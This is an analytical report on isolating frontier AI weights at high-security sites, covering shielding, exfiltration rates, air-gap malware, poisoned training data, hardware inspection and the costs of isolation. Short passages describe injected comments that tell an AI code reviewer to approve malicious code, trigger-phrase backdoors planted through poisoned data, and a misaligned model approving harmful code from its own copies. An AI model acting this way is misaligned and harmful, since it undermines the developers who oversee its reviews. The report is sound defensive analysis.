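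Suppose the signal uses a band 1 gigahertz wide. If signal and noise are equally strong, SNR is 1 and log₂(2) is 1, so the channel can carry 1 gigabit per second. If the defenders push the signal 62 decibels below the noise, SNR falls to 10^(−6.2), or about 0.00000063, because every 10 decibels is a factor of ten in power. Then log₂(1 + SNR) is about 0.00000091, and multiplying by one billion hertz gives roughly 900 bits per second, about a millionth of the original rate.

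At such low signal-to-noise ratios, capacity is almost proportional to signal power. If a badly fitted door lets the signal through 30 decibels stronger than planned, the capacity rises a thousandfold, to about 0.9 megabits per second. The one-terabyte model could then leak in a little over 100 days.

MIRI proposes tolerating a few kilobits per second. At 5 kilobits per second, an uncompressed model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, would take about three and a half years to leak. If a thief could shrink the weights to 1.15 bits each, as Brown and colleagues did with a smaller model, the time would fall to about six months. The one-terabyte model would take 50 years uncompressed and about seven years at 1.15 bits per weight. Leaks add up, as outbound caps do, so a hundred enclosures that each leaked 5 kilobits per second could together release the uncompressed terabyte in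 about six months.

### Shields, filters, noise and inspections

MIRI's example design puts a sheet-metal enclosure around each group of eight racks. A millimetre of steel stops high-frequency radio waves almost completely, so the weak points are the openings for air, water and cables, which all pass through ducts with at least two right-angle bends. Metal sheets and a gap of air separate the racks, and a glass plate under each rack shatters if somebody drills up from a tunnel.

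Cooling could be a serious problem if AI racks are shielded. Bell had to enclose its encryption machine almost completely to contain the signals. According to NSA, the enclosure trapped heat and made maintenance very difficult, and the Signal Corps refused to buy the modified machine. An AI rack gives off far more heat than a wartime cipher machine.

Power lines need filters that let the mains current through and block higher frequencies. But commercial filters also pass frequencies well above the mains frequency, and Power Systems Design's *Preserving Information Security at Data Centres* warns that any stray signal in this range still gets through. MIRI calculates that even with filters, the 64 power cables of an eight-rack group could together carry between 640 kilobits and 4.3 megabits per second. At the higher rate, the one-terabyte model would leak in about three weeks.

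The design therefore adds a jammer, which transmits random noise that an attacker cannot predict. The defenders know the pattern, so they can subtract it from their own sensor's readings and check what remains for other signals. They can also switch the jammer off very briefly and take readings then. MIRI expects noise on the power lines to reduce the leak to tens of bits per second per cable.

Shielding and jamming work less well together if the listener is outside the enclosure. In MIRI's design, the jammer is inside and protects mainly against racks that secretly signal to one another. The metal weakens the jamming as much as the hidden signal, so a receiver outside gets both in the same proportion as one inside, until they fade into the ordinary background noise. An operator worried about outside listeners therefore can't simply add the decibels from shielding to those from jamming.

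Finally, inspectors look for hardware that has no normal use in an AI server, such as an ultrasonic device. They can check most enclosures from outside, open some servers and take a few apart completely.

### The estimate of under one per cent

MIRI estimates that the materials for eight racks cost $35,000 to $150,000. At $4 million per rack, that is 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the equipment. The survey's headline figure is below 1%.

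The estimate comes from three weeks of research, and its author calls it a work in progress. The prices assume mass production for data centres around the world. Manufacturers now make suitable power filters mostly to order and by hand, so the low figure is based on the cost of a filter's components plus an allowance for assembly and testing. A company equipping a single site in 2027 would probably pay more.

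The total also leaves out several large costs, including guards and inspections. Each inspection that took apart ten racks would destroy or disassemble equipment worth tens of millions of dollars. For the initial training of a model, the design may also need hundreds of devices per group to convert light into electricity and back at the boundary, so that no light from the owner's equipment leaves the enclosure. MIRI estimates that these devices would add a single-digit percentage to the cost of the servers. Even 1% would be $320,000 for eight racks, more than twice the upper estimate of the total.

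A developer protecting its own weights could avoid part of this expense. Treaty inspectors want to stop neighbouring groups of racks from exchanging data in secret, so they need many small enclosures. A developer has no reason to stop machines in the same weight enclave from communicating, so it could put one shield around the whole enclave. It also controls the building and what enters it, whereas the inspectors have to assume the owner built the site to deceive them.

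The figure suggests that sheet metal, filters and sensors need not be expensive compared with accelerators. It does not establish the price of a working system, and MIRI itself recommends that interested governments first build a prototype and have experts attack it.

### A thief who can accept being caught

MIRI's argument depends on what the opponent stands to lose. A government secretly breaking an agreement it signed fails as soon as inspectors find one hidden transmitter. Even a modest chance of discovery may deter it, and inspectors can add to its doubts by keeping secret how sensitive their sensors are. A thief who has already copied the weights loses much less if caught. Discovery may end the operation and cause a diplomatic row, but the developer cannot get the copy back.

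Random inspections are also weaker against a thief. If a fraction p of the racks contains hidden hardware, and inspectors always recognise it when they open one, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of n is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A government running secret training would need to alter many machines. If it altered one rack in ten, inspecting ten racks at random would catch it about 65% of the time. A thief might need to alter only one machine, and if that were in one rack out of a thousand, the same inspection would find it about 1% of the time.

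Soviet intelligence showed the patience and evasion that such inspections have to overcome. In 1984, NSA found hidden transmitters in typewriters from the US embassy in Moscow, and it eventually counted 16 there and at the consulate in Leningrad. The operation had gone on for about eight years. The implants sent radio bursts too short for the inspectors' ageing equipment to register, on frequencies close to those of Soviet television stations. Their operators could switch them off remotely when an inspection team arrived. In 1978 a technician X-rayed some of the typewriters but missed the implants because he looked only at the parts that supplied power, and the implants of that time ran on batteries.

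The NSA discovered the first implant after shipping 11 tons of equipment home and comparing X-rays of each item with those of an untouched model. The technician who saw it said he had been lucky. The case is strong evidence against relying on partial inspections or occasional radio sweeps, but weaker evidence against MIRI's sensors, which would be much closer to the equipment and could record continuously. It also supports the survey's view that a thorough teardown can find what other methods miss.

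Soviet agents most likely installed the implants while Soviet customs held the typewriters. Servers also pass through many hands on their way to a data centre. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to X-ray critical hardware, analyse its materials and test it electrically before first use, and to repeat these checks periodically.

### Keys and other short secrets

The typewriter implants transmitted very little data. Each stored up to eight four-bit characters before sending them. Somebody typing five characters a second would have produced 20 bits per second, which was enough to make the typewriters a valuable source for years.

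Weights are safe at that rate, but a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about 13 seconds. At the 5 kilobits per second in MIRI's example, the key would leak in a twentieth of a second. Even the magnetic channel that passes through a metal cage could leak the key in under seven seconds. A page of text would take ten minutes on that channel, so research ideas are exposed as well.

A thief who already has one of the encrypted drives that carry models between enclaves can use one such key to read the weights. No limit in kilobits per second prevents this. The SL5 draft's protected key store would stop malicious server software from obtaining the key but might not stop an implant in the chip itself. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest dividing control of the most important keys among several people. If the parts of a key stay on separate machines until someone has to open the drive, one implant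 is less likely to capture them all. The operator still needs to guard an encrypted drive as closely as unencrypted weights.

### How much shielding an SL5 site needs

The SL5 draft requires radio shielding and dedicated power conditioning in every Red Zone. In weight enclaves, it also requires shielded racks that meet NSA 94-106, a US specification for shielded enclosures. MIRI cites tests in which some enclosures designed to this specification weakened radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion, between 100 megahertz and 10 gigahertz. But MIRI's design uses cheaper enclosures, because AI racks need so much air, power and fibre that meeting the full specification would be complicated. MIRI's price estimate therefore doesn't show what the SL5 racks would cost.

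Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether racks need the full specification or a reduced one, or which TEMPEST zone class should apply to Red Zones. The class depends roughly on how close an eavesdropper could get.

Keeping outsiders at a distance has long been a cheaper alternative to shielding equipment. After rejecting Bell's enclosed machine, the Signal Corps told commanders to control an area about 100 feet across. A later policy set the distance at 200 feet in every direction. NSA calls that figure "quite arbitrary" because it was based on how much land most stations could guard. A remote data centre may control several hundred metres of surrounding land, but an office in San Francisco may have a stranger on the other side of the wall, and its screens and keyboards handle research ideas in plain text. The office therefore probably needs good shielding against accidental emanations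 more than the data centre does.

A company could decide how much shielding to install by measuring the signals that leak from its building. GAO's *DOD Tempest Protection* (1986) recommended that the US Department of Defense evaluate each case before installing countermeasures, to avoid unnecessary spending and ensure adequate protection. The department adopted the idea in 1990. An AI developer could run its cluster on a harmless model and look for signals at the fence, on the power lines and on the pipes. Such a test would not find a dormant implant, so it can justify lighter shielding only against accidental leaks.

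The encryptors on lines between sites need their own test. They have to meet FIPS 140-3, but that standard no longer mentions TEMPEST, according to Jaikaran and Benson. A certificate therefore does not guarantee that an encryptor keeps unencrypted data from leaking onto the outgoing line. In 1951, the CIA used such a leak to read messages from Bell's old machine a quarter of a mile away.

Private companies may struggle to judge this on their own, because Jaikaran and Benson found that the government's technical specifications for controlling emanations are not public. *Brown, Wyden Urge Federal Watchdog to Investigate an Unmonitored Surveillance Technique* (2026), from Shontel Brown's office, reports that two members of Congress asked the government's auditors in March 2026 to investigate whether federal agencies and electronics manufacturers have adequate defences.

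If time is short, MIRI would deal first with radio signals from standard components and with power lines. That order makes sense for an SL5 site too, because an intruder could use either path with software alone, without smuggling in a transmitter.

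## Whether incoming software and data defeat the isolation

Shielding and caps on outbound data limit what leaves an isolated site, but the site still has to take in software updates, spare parts and training data. An attacker can hide something harmful in any of these, and one who wants to sabotage the site rather than steal from it doesn't need to get any data out.

### Past attacks on isolated networks

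Stuxnet, a computer worm built to damage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, shows how malicious code can reach machines with no outside connection. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes the earliest known version. It spread only through project files for Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers use to program industrial controllers. When someone plugged a drive into an infected computer, the worm added itself to any project files on the drive. It then infected the next computer where an engineer opened one of those files. Infected machines on an isolated network passed updates to one another, so one drive carrying a new version could update them all.

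The attackers registered Stuxnet's control servers in November 2005, and the public first learned of the worm in the summer of 2010. It didn't need to send anything out of Natanz. One version recorded normal sensor readings and replayed them while it closed valves on the centrifuges. It is unclear whether that version did any damage.

Later versions of Stuxnet spread from outside companies. The security firm Symantec traced about 12,000 infections to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Patient Zero Attack Targets Revealed* identifies them as suppliers of industrial control systems and reports that researchers doubted whether the worm had reached them on USB drives. Symantec's data gives this doubt some support, because one computer was infected only 12 hours after the worm was compiled. That leaves little time to deliver a drive, although the recorded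 times may be wrong. For an AI data centre, the equivalent suppliers would be the contractors who program the cooling plant or maintain the servers.

In 2008, a worm called agent.btz got onto classified US military networks. According to CHDS, a US centre for homeland security education, Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn said that someone in the Middle East had used a thumb drive to move data from an unclassified network to a classified one. Staff at an isolated AI laboratory would have to do much the same to bring in a file from outside. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) reports that the clean-up took nearly 14 months. The head of US Strategic Command asked how many computers were on the network and still had no answer more than a month later. Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence service, but some of the people who had fought the worm were not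 convinced, and they could not establish whether any data had got out.

The security firm ESET (2021) compared all 17 sets of tools then publicly known to target air-gapped networks. All 17 used USB drives to cross the gap and were built for spying. More than three-quarters used malicious shortcuts or "autorun" files, which can make Windows start a program when someone plugs in a drive or opens a folder on it. About half could only send data out, while the others could also receive commands. Most relied on staff plugging the same drive into both an internet-connected computer and the isolated network, but a few apparently needed an accomplice on site.

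ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes how a drive can carry messages to and from an isolated computer. GoldenJackal, a spying group, targeted a South Asian embassy in Belarus. When an employee plugged a compromised drive into an isolated computer and clicked on what looked like a folder, a hidden program installed itself and copied a description of the computer to the drive. Once the drive was back in an internet-connected PC, malware there sent the description to the attackers and saved the programs they sent back onto the drive. When the drive was next plugged into the isolated computer, those programs ran without another click. ESET detected the tools at the embassy in August 2019 and again in July 2021, and a newer set at a government organisation in the European Union at various times between May 2022 and March 2024.

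States are still developing such tools. Park (2026), in *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*, describes a North Korean campaign discovered in December 2025. One program hides the files on a drive and replaces them with shortcuts of the same names, so anyone who tries to open a file starts the malware. Another stores commands and stolen files in a folder disguised as the Windows Recycle Bin. Park does not name any isolated site the group breached. IBM's *Hive0154, aka Mustang Panda, drops updated Toneshell backdoor* reports a USB worm that runs only on computers in Thailand, and suggests its operators may be trying to reach isolated government systems.

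None of these victims was an AI data centre, and the record includes only discovered attacks. Security firms find much new malware through reports from their customers' computers, but isolated machines do not send such reports. ESET found no confirmed case of attackers crossing an air gap by radio, sound or another covert signal, but such attacks might be harder to discover. The survey is strong evidence that USB drives are a common route, but weaker evidence that states do not use covert signals.

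In GoldenJackal's method, stolen data leaves on the drive's return trip. A site can prevent this by bringing deliveries in through a data diode, or on drives that staff destroy inside. Neither measure would have stopped Stuxnet from doing damage. ESET (2021) also recommends cleaning every drive before use, disabling unneeded USB ports and blocking programs from running directly from a drive.

### A software update from delivery to installation

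Suppose volunteers release a new version of a library that unpacks compressed files. Under the SL5 draft, a computer in a staging area physically separate from the internal network first downloads the update and checks the publisher's digital signature.

A valid signature does not prove that code is safe. Stuxnet's makers signed some of its files with certificates belonging to two hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron, and the issuer did not revoke the first certificate until almost six months later. In 2020, attackers altered SolarWinds' network-management software before the company signed it, so customers received malicious updates with genuine signatures.

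Next, software scans the update for known malware, compares it with the previous version and runs it on an isolated test machine to record which files it opens. A language model can also read every changed line, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may write code to deceive an AI reviewer, for example by including a comment that instructs the model to approve the code.

The draft's overview says that incoming data stays in the staging area until it has passed both automated detection and human review, but the detailed rules require human review only for items that the automated checks flag. Under the detailed rules, malicious material that the checks miss could enter without anyone reading it. Having a person read every change in updates to critical programs would be safer.

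Staff can also build the program from its source code instead of installing the publisher's finished file. If two separately managed machines produce identical files, an attacker would probably have needed to compromise both to alter the result. This would have helped against the SolarWinds attack if customers had possessed the source code, because the attackers inserted their changes during the company's own build.

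Rebuilding does not help if the source is malicious. In 2024, a contributor to XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, added a back door after spending more than two years gaining the maintainer's trust. Part of it was in the public code, but the instructions that activated it were only in the packaged release, so an operator who built the program from that release would have included a working back door.

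Operators usually cannot rebuild firmware from source, because manufacturers rarely share it. Even with the source, an operator could not install its own build on an SL5 accelerator, which accepts only firmware signed by the manufacturer. The site therefore has to trust the manufacturer's staff, build machines and signing key.

Once staff approve the update, they sign it with the site's own key, and the enclave's machines do not run it without that signature. The update crosses the boundary through a data diode or on a drive, and a computer inside verifies the signature again.

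Finally, staff install the update on a few machines and watch for problems before they install it everywhere. This catches ordinary faults and careless attacks but is much less useful against code that activates only on a particular target. Stuxnet 0.5 checked for equipment labels that matched those at Natanz, and its attack code could then wait about 30 days for the plant to reach a steady state. A week on test machines with different equipment would not have revealed the attack.

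### Poisoned training data

Training data is harder to screen than software because a harmful document can look like ordinary text. In data poisoning, an attacker adds examples that teach a model a hidden behaviour, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears.

Poisoning a model may not take many examples. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents could teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About the same number worked for models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the larger models had trained on more than 20 times as much data. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, so the experiment does not show that subtle sabotage of a frontier model would be as easy.

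A new dataset goes through the same staging area as software. Automated detectors look for poisoned examples and for instructions meant to manipulate a model. The draft requires this for text, code, images, audio and video, whatever their intended use, with stricter thresholds for training data. Anything that fails goes into quarantine until a person decides whether to release it. If there is too much to read, reviewers may examine only a sample.

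Thiergart and colleagues admit that reliable detection does not yet exist and that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. They have also not settled how to test or certify a detector. Their draft requires companies to pay for research on better detectors, but this does not help a company that needs to train a model now.

Human reviewers cannot make up for weak detectors. A dataset of ten trillion tokens contains about 7.5 trillion words. At 250 words a minute and 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need 250,000 years to read it all. If the detectors flagged one document in 1,000, reading the flagged documents would still take 250 years. A random sample of 0.01% of the documents would take 25 years to read and have only a 2.5% chance of including any of 250 poisoned ones.

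NSA guidance recommends tracking where data came from and using digital signatures. These measures can show that nobody has altered a dataset since its owner signed it. But if an attacker put poisoned text on a public website before collection, the signature only confirms that the poisoned text hasn't changed since signing. Licensed books and older archives are safer from this attack than recent web pages, though a developer that used only those would give up a lot of current information.

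The draft also tells operators to record which version of a detector screened each dataset, so that they can screen it again when detectors improve. This helps against an opponent who plants material years before needing it. But several models may have learned from the material by the time the operator finds it, so the operator also needs to record which models used which data, and may have to retrain some of them.

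Models from outside can carry the same kind of hidden behaviour. NIST's draft counts tampering with pre-trained models as a supply-chain threat, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*. Models are harder to review than documents because a reviewer cannot find hidden behaviour by reading the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues are particularly concerned about attacks that combine poisoned data with malicious software. For example, poisoned data might teach a model to overlook one unusual programming pattern. A malicious update that used the pattern could later pass the model's code review.

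Isolation limits what an attacker can do with a poisoned model, because an outsider cannot type the trigger phrase or read the answer. But the phrase could arrive in another dataset or a research paper that somebody brings in, and an attacker can sabotage work without seeing the model's output. In a laboratory where models run most of the experiments, a model that made slightly worse choices could waste months before anyone suspected the training data.

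### Inspecting hardware

Inspectors check hardware by comparing it with a trusted unit. X-rays can reveal an added component or a changed circuit board. Chemical analysis can expose a counterfeit made from different materials, and electrical tests can detect a part that draws unexpected power. Inspectors can also read the firmware and compare it with the manufacturer's published version.

The SL5 draft requires companies to test the security features on a sample of new accelerators. Testers try to read protected memory from the server and to install unsigned firmware, and both attempts should fail. They also check that the accelerator can prove its identity. These tests show whether the advertised protections work under normal conditions, but they would miss a back door that opens only after a secret sequence of inputs.

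The chance that a random sample of accelerators includes an altered one follows the same formula as for rack inspections, where p is the altered share and n the number inspected:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a site receives 10,000 accelerators and an attacker has altered 100 of them, or 1%. Inspecting 100 gives a 63% chance of finding at least one altered unit, and inspecting 299 gives a 95% chance. If the attacker has altered only ten, inspecting 299 gives a 26% chance, which falls to about 3% if only one has been altered.

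These figures assume that inspectors recognise every altered unit they examine. If they recognise only half, the 95% falls to 78%. Staff should also choose the sample themselves after delivery, because a supplier who knew which units they would inspect could make sure those were clean.

Sampling may not work at all if someone has changed the chip's design, because every unit would then contain the same back door, including the one that inspectors use for comparison. The draft therefore asks chip makers to protect design and manufacturing against tampering. It also recommends buying from several suppliers where possible, but only a few companies make accelerators suitable for frontier models.

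Spare parts give an attacker more chances, because a site that receives five a day will take in more than 9,000 over five years, and one altered part may be enough. The operator can buy many of the spares before the site opens and store them under guard. It can also buy ordinary parts from general stock without telling the seller where they will go, which makes it harder for an attacker to tamper with the right shipment.

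The outbound cap makes an implant a poor way to steal the weights of a large model, but an implant could still leak an encryption key or disrupt a training run.

### The dispute over slow patching

All this checking delays security fixes and adds to staff costs. AI has made the delay more dangerous because it helps people find flaws and write attacks faster.

When developers release a fix for a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that many public websites use, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. An AI model can then help them write an attack before many operators have installed the fix. In January 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI was highly likely to make it harder to fix known flaws before attackers exploit them.

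Attackers can also exploit old flaws behind an air gap. Stuxnet's later versions spread inside local networks partly through a roughly two-year-old Windows flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. Because infected machines could update one another, a single drive could have brought a newly written attack to an implant dormant for years.

The argument for waiting is that a flaw is dangerous only if an attacker can get data to the program that contains it. Anyone can send a request to a public web server running PHP, but an isolated research network has no such server.

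Installing a fix is also risky, because the fix might be malicious. If one update in 10,000 were malicious and got through every check, a site that installed 1,000 a year would have about a 10% chance of installing at least one. Waiting gives other users time to discover the problem. An engineer discovered the XZ Utils back door about five weeks after its release, so a site that waited six weeks would have avoided it. But a short delay may not be enough. The malicious SolarWinds updates went out from March 2020, and the public did not learn of them until December.

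How long a fix can wait therefore depends on whether the program handles material from outside. Programs that unpack deliveries, open documents or read USB drives do so even at an isolated site. ESET counted more than ten critical flaws over a single decade in how Windows handles shortcuts, and shortcuts were one of the main ways malware got onto isolated machines. Staff should test and install fixes for such programs as soon as they can. Until a fix is installed, the site can stop accepting deliveries. Fixes for software that never handles outside material can usually wait for a scheduled release.

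A frontier laboratory may not need to wait for outside fixes, since its own models could look for flaws in the software it uses and write repairs inside the isolated network. People or a separately trained model would still have to check the repairs, because a poisoned model might leave a flaw in place or add one.

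## What isolation costs in money, staff and research speed

An isolated site needs guards, couriers, reviewers and spare parts, and its accelerators sometimes sit idle until one of these is available. No operator appears to have published the cost of a complete SL5 facility. The available figures come from secure offices, classified computing centres and a few expert estimates, so several costs below are worked examples with assumed numbers. They suggest that construction is one of the smaller expenses, and that lost machine time and lost customers could cost far more.

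### The price of idle accelerators

Suppose a developer buys a cluster for $10 billion and writes it off evenly over four years, because newer chips will have overtaken it by then. The cluster loses $2.5 billion in value each year, or about $6.8 million a day, whether or not it does useful work. If isolation wastes 1% of the cluster's time, it costs the developer $25 million a year. The true loss is probably higher, since this figure leaves out salaries and the value of the lost research.

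### Secure rooms and duplicate equipment

US agencies call rooms that meet the ICD 705 rules sensitive compartmented information facilities, or SCIFs. In early 2025, Area Development, a magazine about business sites, put their average cost at $350 to $1,000 per square foot. The consultancy Plante Moran (2026) estimates around $500 for larger SCIFs and often more than $1,000 for small or complicated ones. Labour helps raise the cost, because everyone who works on the build has to be a US citizen and some need security clearance.

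Both are rough trade estimates of the full price, but a developer would need some kind of building anyway, so only the amount added for security is a cost of isolation. The US Army's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) starts from the price of an ordinary administrative building and adjusts it for secure construction and security labour.

At MIRI's price of $4 million per rack, the $10 billion cluster has 2,500 racks. If each needs 60 square feet including aisles, the halls cover 150,000 square feet, and offices for a few hundred researchers might add 50,000. At $500 to $1,000 per square foot, the total is $100 million to $200 million, or 1% to 2% of the price of the cluster. Data halls could cost more than this because they have heavier floors than offices and many more openings for air, water and power. The draft's shielded racks would cost extra,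 and MIRI's low estimate for suppressing signals is based on cheaper enclosures.

Late delivery of parts could cost as much as the secure rooms themselves. Bryan Construction's *How to Build a SCIF* says soundproof doors and power filters can take up to a year to arrive. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, or over 5% of its value. At that rate, a three-month delay would cost about $125 million. An operator can avoid most of this by ordering early. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the Harris brothers' report for Gladstone AI, says new gas-fired plants big enough for such sites currently take five to seven years, so a developer that has to wait for power may have plenty of time to get the doors and filters.

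The operator also has to buy many things twice. Staff need a second computer for email, the staging area needs its own servers, and each end of a long-distance line needs two encryptors. A site that cannot get replacement parts overnight needs a larger stock of spares. Keeping an extra 2% of its accelerators in storage would tie up about $200 million.

Spending on supply-chain security has no obvious stopping point. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of the world's baseboard management controller chips, and the Harris brothers want an American alternative. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence is to control every component from the mine to its installation. No AI developer could afford that, so all of them have to accept some risk from suppliers.

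Some protection is cheap. Former special forces operators told the Harris brothers that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion facility out of action for more than six months, and one operator said simple additions would block the cheapest versions of this attack. Under the same four-year write-off, six idle months at such a facility would cost $250 million.

Published estimates for whole facilities are much vaguer. Nevo expects a national programme of full-scale SL5 sites to need "tens of billions" of dollars. He gives no breakdown, and a frontier cluster can cost that much without special security, so his figure does not show how much isolation adds to the cost. An expert who works with frontier laboratories told the Harris brothers that even SL4 would take at least one and a half to two years and a "massive investment". A former cyber operative they interviewed called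 SL5 a "mega-project" and knew of no ultra-secure project of that size that needed so much specialised equipment at short notice.

### Vetting, escorts and repairs

Waiting for a background check can cost far more than the check itself. In recent years, the US government has charged its agencies roughly $5,000 to $6,000 for a top-secret investigation, so checking 1,000 employees would cost at most about $6 million. But in early 2025 a top-secret clearance took around eight months on average. If a researcher costs $600,000 a year and can do only half of the intended work during those eight months, the delay wastes $200,000, more than thirty times the fee.

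A company cannot get government clearances for anyone it chooses, so Thiergart and colleagues propose private vetting, which at the two highest levels includes interviews with the employee and references. Custodians of the weights would also have to accept intensive monitoring and limits on what they can do after they leave, which would make the jobs harder to fill. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting is good enough against a state and suggest that companies may need government help. Relying on government clearances would shrink the pool of candidates, because clearances generally require US citizenship and many researchers at American AI companies are foreign nationals.

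The two-person rule roughly doubles the staff needed for each guarded area. One person working 40 hours covers less than a quarter of a 168-hour week. Allowing for holidays and illness, an operator needs about five people to keep one position filled at all times, and ten to keep two filled. If each person costs $250,000 a year including overheads, a single area costs $2.5 million a year. Ten areas would cost $25 million, the same as losing 1% of the cluster's time.

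NIST's notes on the two-person rule advise rotating the pairs to make collusion harder, and considering emergencies in which nobody can wait for a second person. Staff need some flexibility because, if a coolant pipe bursts while one of the pair is away, following the rule strictly could let the leak destroy equipment worth more than a year of guards' wages.

Isolation makes repairs expensive when they need a supplier's expert. On a connected site, the expert might log in and fix a fault within two hours. On an isolated site, the expert has to travel, pass the entrance checks and work with an escort. If this takes two days and the fault idles 5% of the cluster, the wait costs about $685,000. If the fault stops a training run that uses the whole cluster, the same wait costs almost $14 million. For less than that, an operator could pay the supplier to keep 20 engineers permanently on site for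 a year, at $500,000 each or $10 million in total.

### Experiments that wait for approval

Isolation slows some research much more than other research. Suppose a is the share of a project's time that researchers normally spend working directly on protected weights, and isolation makes that part take k times as long. If everything else takes the same time as before, the whole project takes

1 + a(k − 1)

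times as long. For a team that spends 5% of its time on protected weights, tripling the time for that work makes the project 10% longer. For an interpretability team that spends 40% of its time there, the project takes 80% longer. A team that cleans training data may notice no difference. Nobody appears to have published either number for a frontier laboratory, and the Task Force's planned productivity measurements could help to supply them.

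Small mistakes are one reason k could be large. If a program stops because of a misspelt name, a researcher on an ordinary machine can correct it and try again in two minutes. Inside a weight enclave, where the draft bans interactive coding, the corrected program needs testing and a new signature. If that takes four hours, five trivial mistakes add 20 hours of delay. Researchers could catch most of them by first running the program on a small, unprotected model that uses the same commands. They would still encounter errors that appear only at full size, such as running out of memory.

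Delays need not idle the accelerators for as long as they hold up the researchers. If staff keep a queue of approved programs, the machines can run the next one while someone corrects the last, though the next one may be less important. Suppose the weight enclave contains 40% of the cluster and is idle 10% of the time because no program is ready. The developer then loses 4% of the cluster's capacity, or $100 million a year. Hiring 100 more reviewers at $500,000 each would cost half as much, so a developer with expensive chips should be willing to pay for a lot of reviewing.

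Researchers also lose outside tools. A team on a connected network can start using a new online service within minutes, but on an isolated network the supplier has to agree to provide an offline version, and staff have to check it, install it and keep it updated. A laboratory might need to do this for dozens of products. AI companies have an advantage over other employers because they can run their own models inside the network to write code and answer questions, but they would still have to build any surrounding software they had been buying from someone else.

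The approval delay matters more as AI gets faster. If a model can write an experiment in ten minutes but must wait four hours for approval, waiting takes up 96% of the total time. The model can prepare other experiments while it waits, but it cannot use the pending result to plan them. An AI reviewer could shorten the wait, although a poisoned or misaligned model might approve harmful code written by another copy of itself. The draft is mainly meant for laboratories where models do most of the research, so the delay could become the biggest drawback of isolation.

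### Customers behind a narrow line

A developer that isolates its best model can still sell a weaker one, but customers may prefer a rival's stronger model. If it instead sells the best model's answers under a cap on outbound data, the cap limits its income.

The table assumes a price of $25 per million tokens and a line always running at full capacity. The last column gives the price at which sales would cover the cluster's $2.5 billion annual write-off.

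| Outbound cap | Time to steal the one-terabyte model | Tokens sold per year | Annual sales | Price per million tokens to cover the write-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 megabits per second, 16 bits per token | 116 days | 1.6 trillion | $39 million | $1,600 |
| 51 kilobits per second, 16 bits per token | 5 years | 100 billion | $2.5 million | $25,000 |
| 51 kilobits per second, compressed to 1 bit per token | 5 years | 1.6 trillion | $40 million | $1,600 |

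At $25,000 per million tokens, a 500-token answer would cost $12.50. A drug company might pay that for help with an important experiment, but the developer would need to sell 200 million such answers a year. Compression greatly lowers the necessary price, but it is still 64 times the assumed market price. The owner of a frontier cluster behind a strict cap therefore has to justify the expense mainly by using the cluster for its own research, or by selling secure capacity to a government that pays whether or not it uses every token.

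Holding a model back can be costly even when the developer releases it later. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed its first version of Claude by roughly six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, and that he thought this had "real commercial consequences". Anthropic survived the loss and went public in November 2026. But this was one delay at the start of the market, whereas an isolated laboratory would give up sales of its best model for as long as it stayed isolated.

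### Isolated systems already in use

Cloud companies have long run isolated regions for governments. Fierce Network's *Air-gapped clouds fill a weird niche. Here's what you need to know* describes Microsoft's Azure Government Top Secret cloud, which opened in 2021, and similar products from Google and Amazon. Customers move data in and out by hand. Google said its customers could fetch new versions of models from a secure repository and install them without connecting the machine to the internet.

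In May 2024, Microsoft made a version of GPT-4 available to US intelligence agencies on a cloud isolated from the internet. The model could read users' files but did not learn from them. GPT-4 had by then been public for about 14 months. William Chappell, Microsoft's technology chief for strategic missions, told Bloomberg that the work had taken 18 months. This is good evidence of how long a first deployment can take, though later ones may well be quicker.

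Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, agreed in January 2025 to run OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. The laboratory later moved Venado to a classified network, where scientists from the Livermore and Sandia laboratories could also use the models. This shows that a leading developer will put the weights of a valuable model inside a government's isolated facility. It is very little evidence about doing frontier AI research in isolation, because OpenAI's researchers continued to develop models elsewhere.

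*Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a service for US agencies that want to train NVIDIA's open models further on their own data, using isolated machines. The agencies keep the resulting weights. But adapting a finished model is much easier than creating a new frontier model, and anyone can already download the original weights.

Isolated AI systems are usually meant to protect the user's data. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, recommends them for the same reason in national defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure. One of its examples is the leak of Samsung's source code through ChatGPT. Unlike an agency that wants to keep its questions secret, a developer competing to build the next model cannot accept an older one.

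National-laboratory supercomputers are a better precedent for research, because scientists write and change large programs on classified networks there. Lawrence Livermore's El Capitan cost about $600 million and contains more than 44,000 accelerators. The laboratory ran unclassified work on El Capitan in early 2025 before moving the machine to classified use. For unclassified research, it also has Tuolumne, which has the same design and is about a tenth the size.

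Both practices reduce the drawbacks of isolation. Suppliers' engineers can help fix early faults while the large machine is still open, and outside scientists can keep using the small one after the large one is isolated. An AI developer could do the same, though a patient opponent could use the open period to plant something in the large machine. A twin a tenth the size of the example cluster would cost about $1 billion, so it would make sense only if the developer needed a separate machine for public models anyway.

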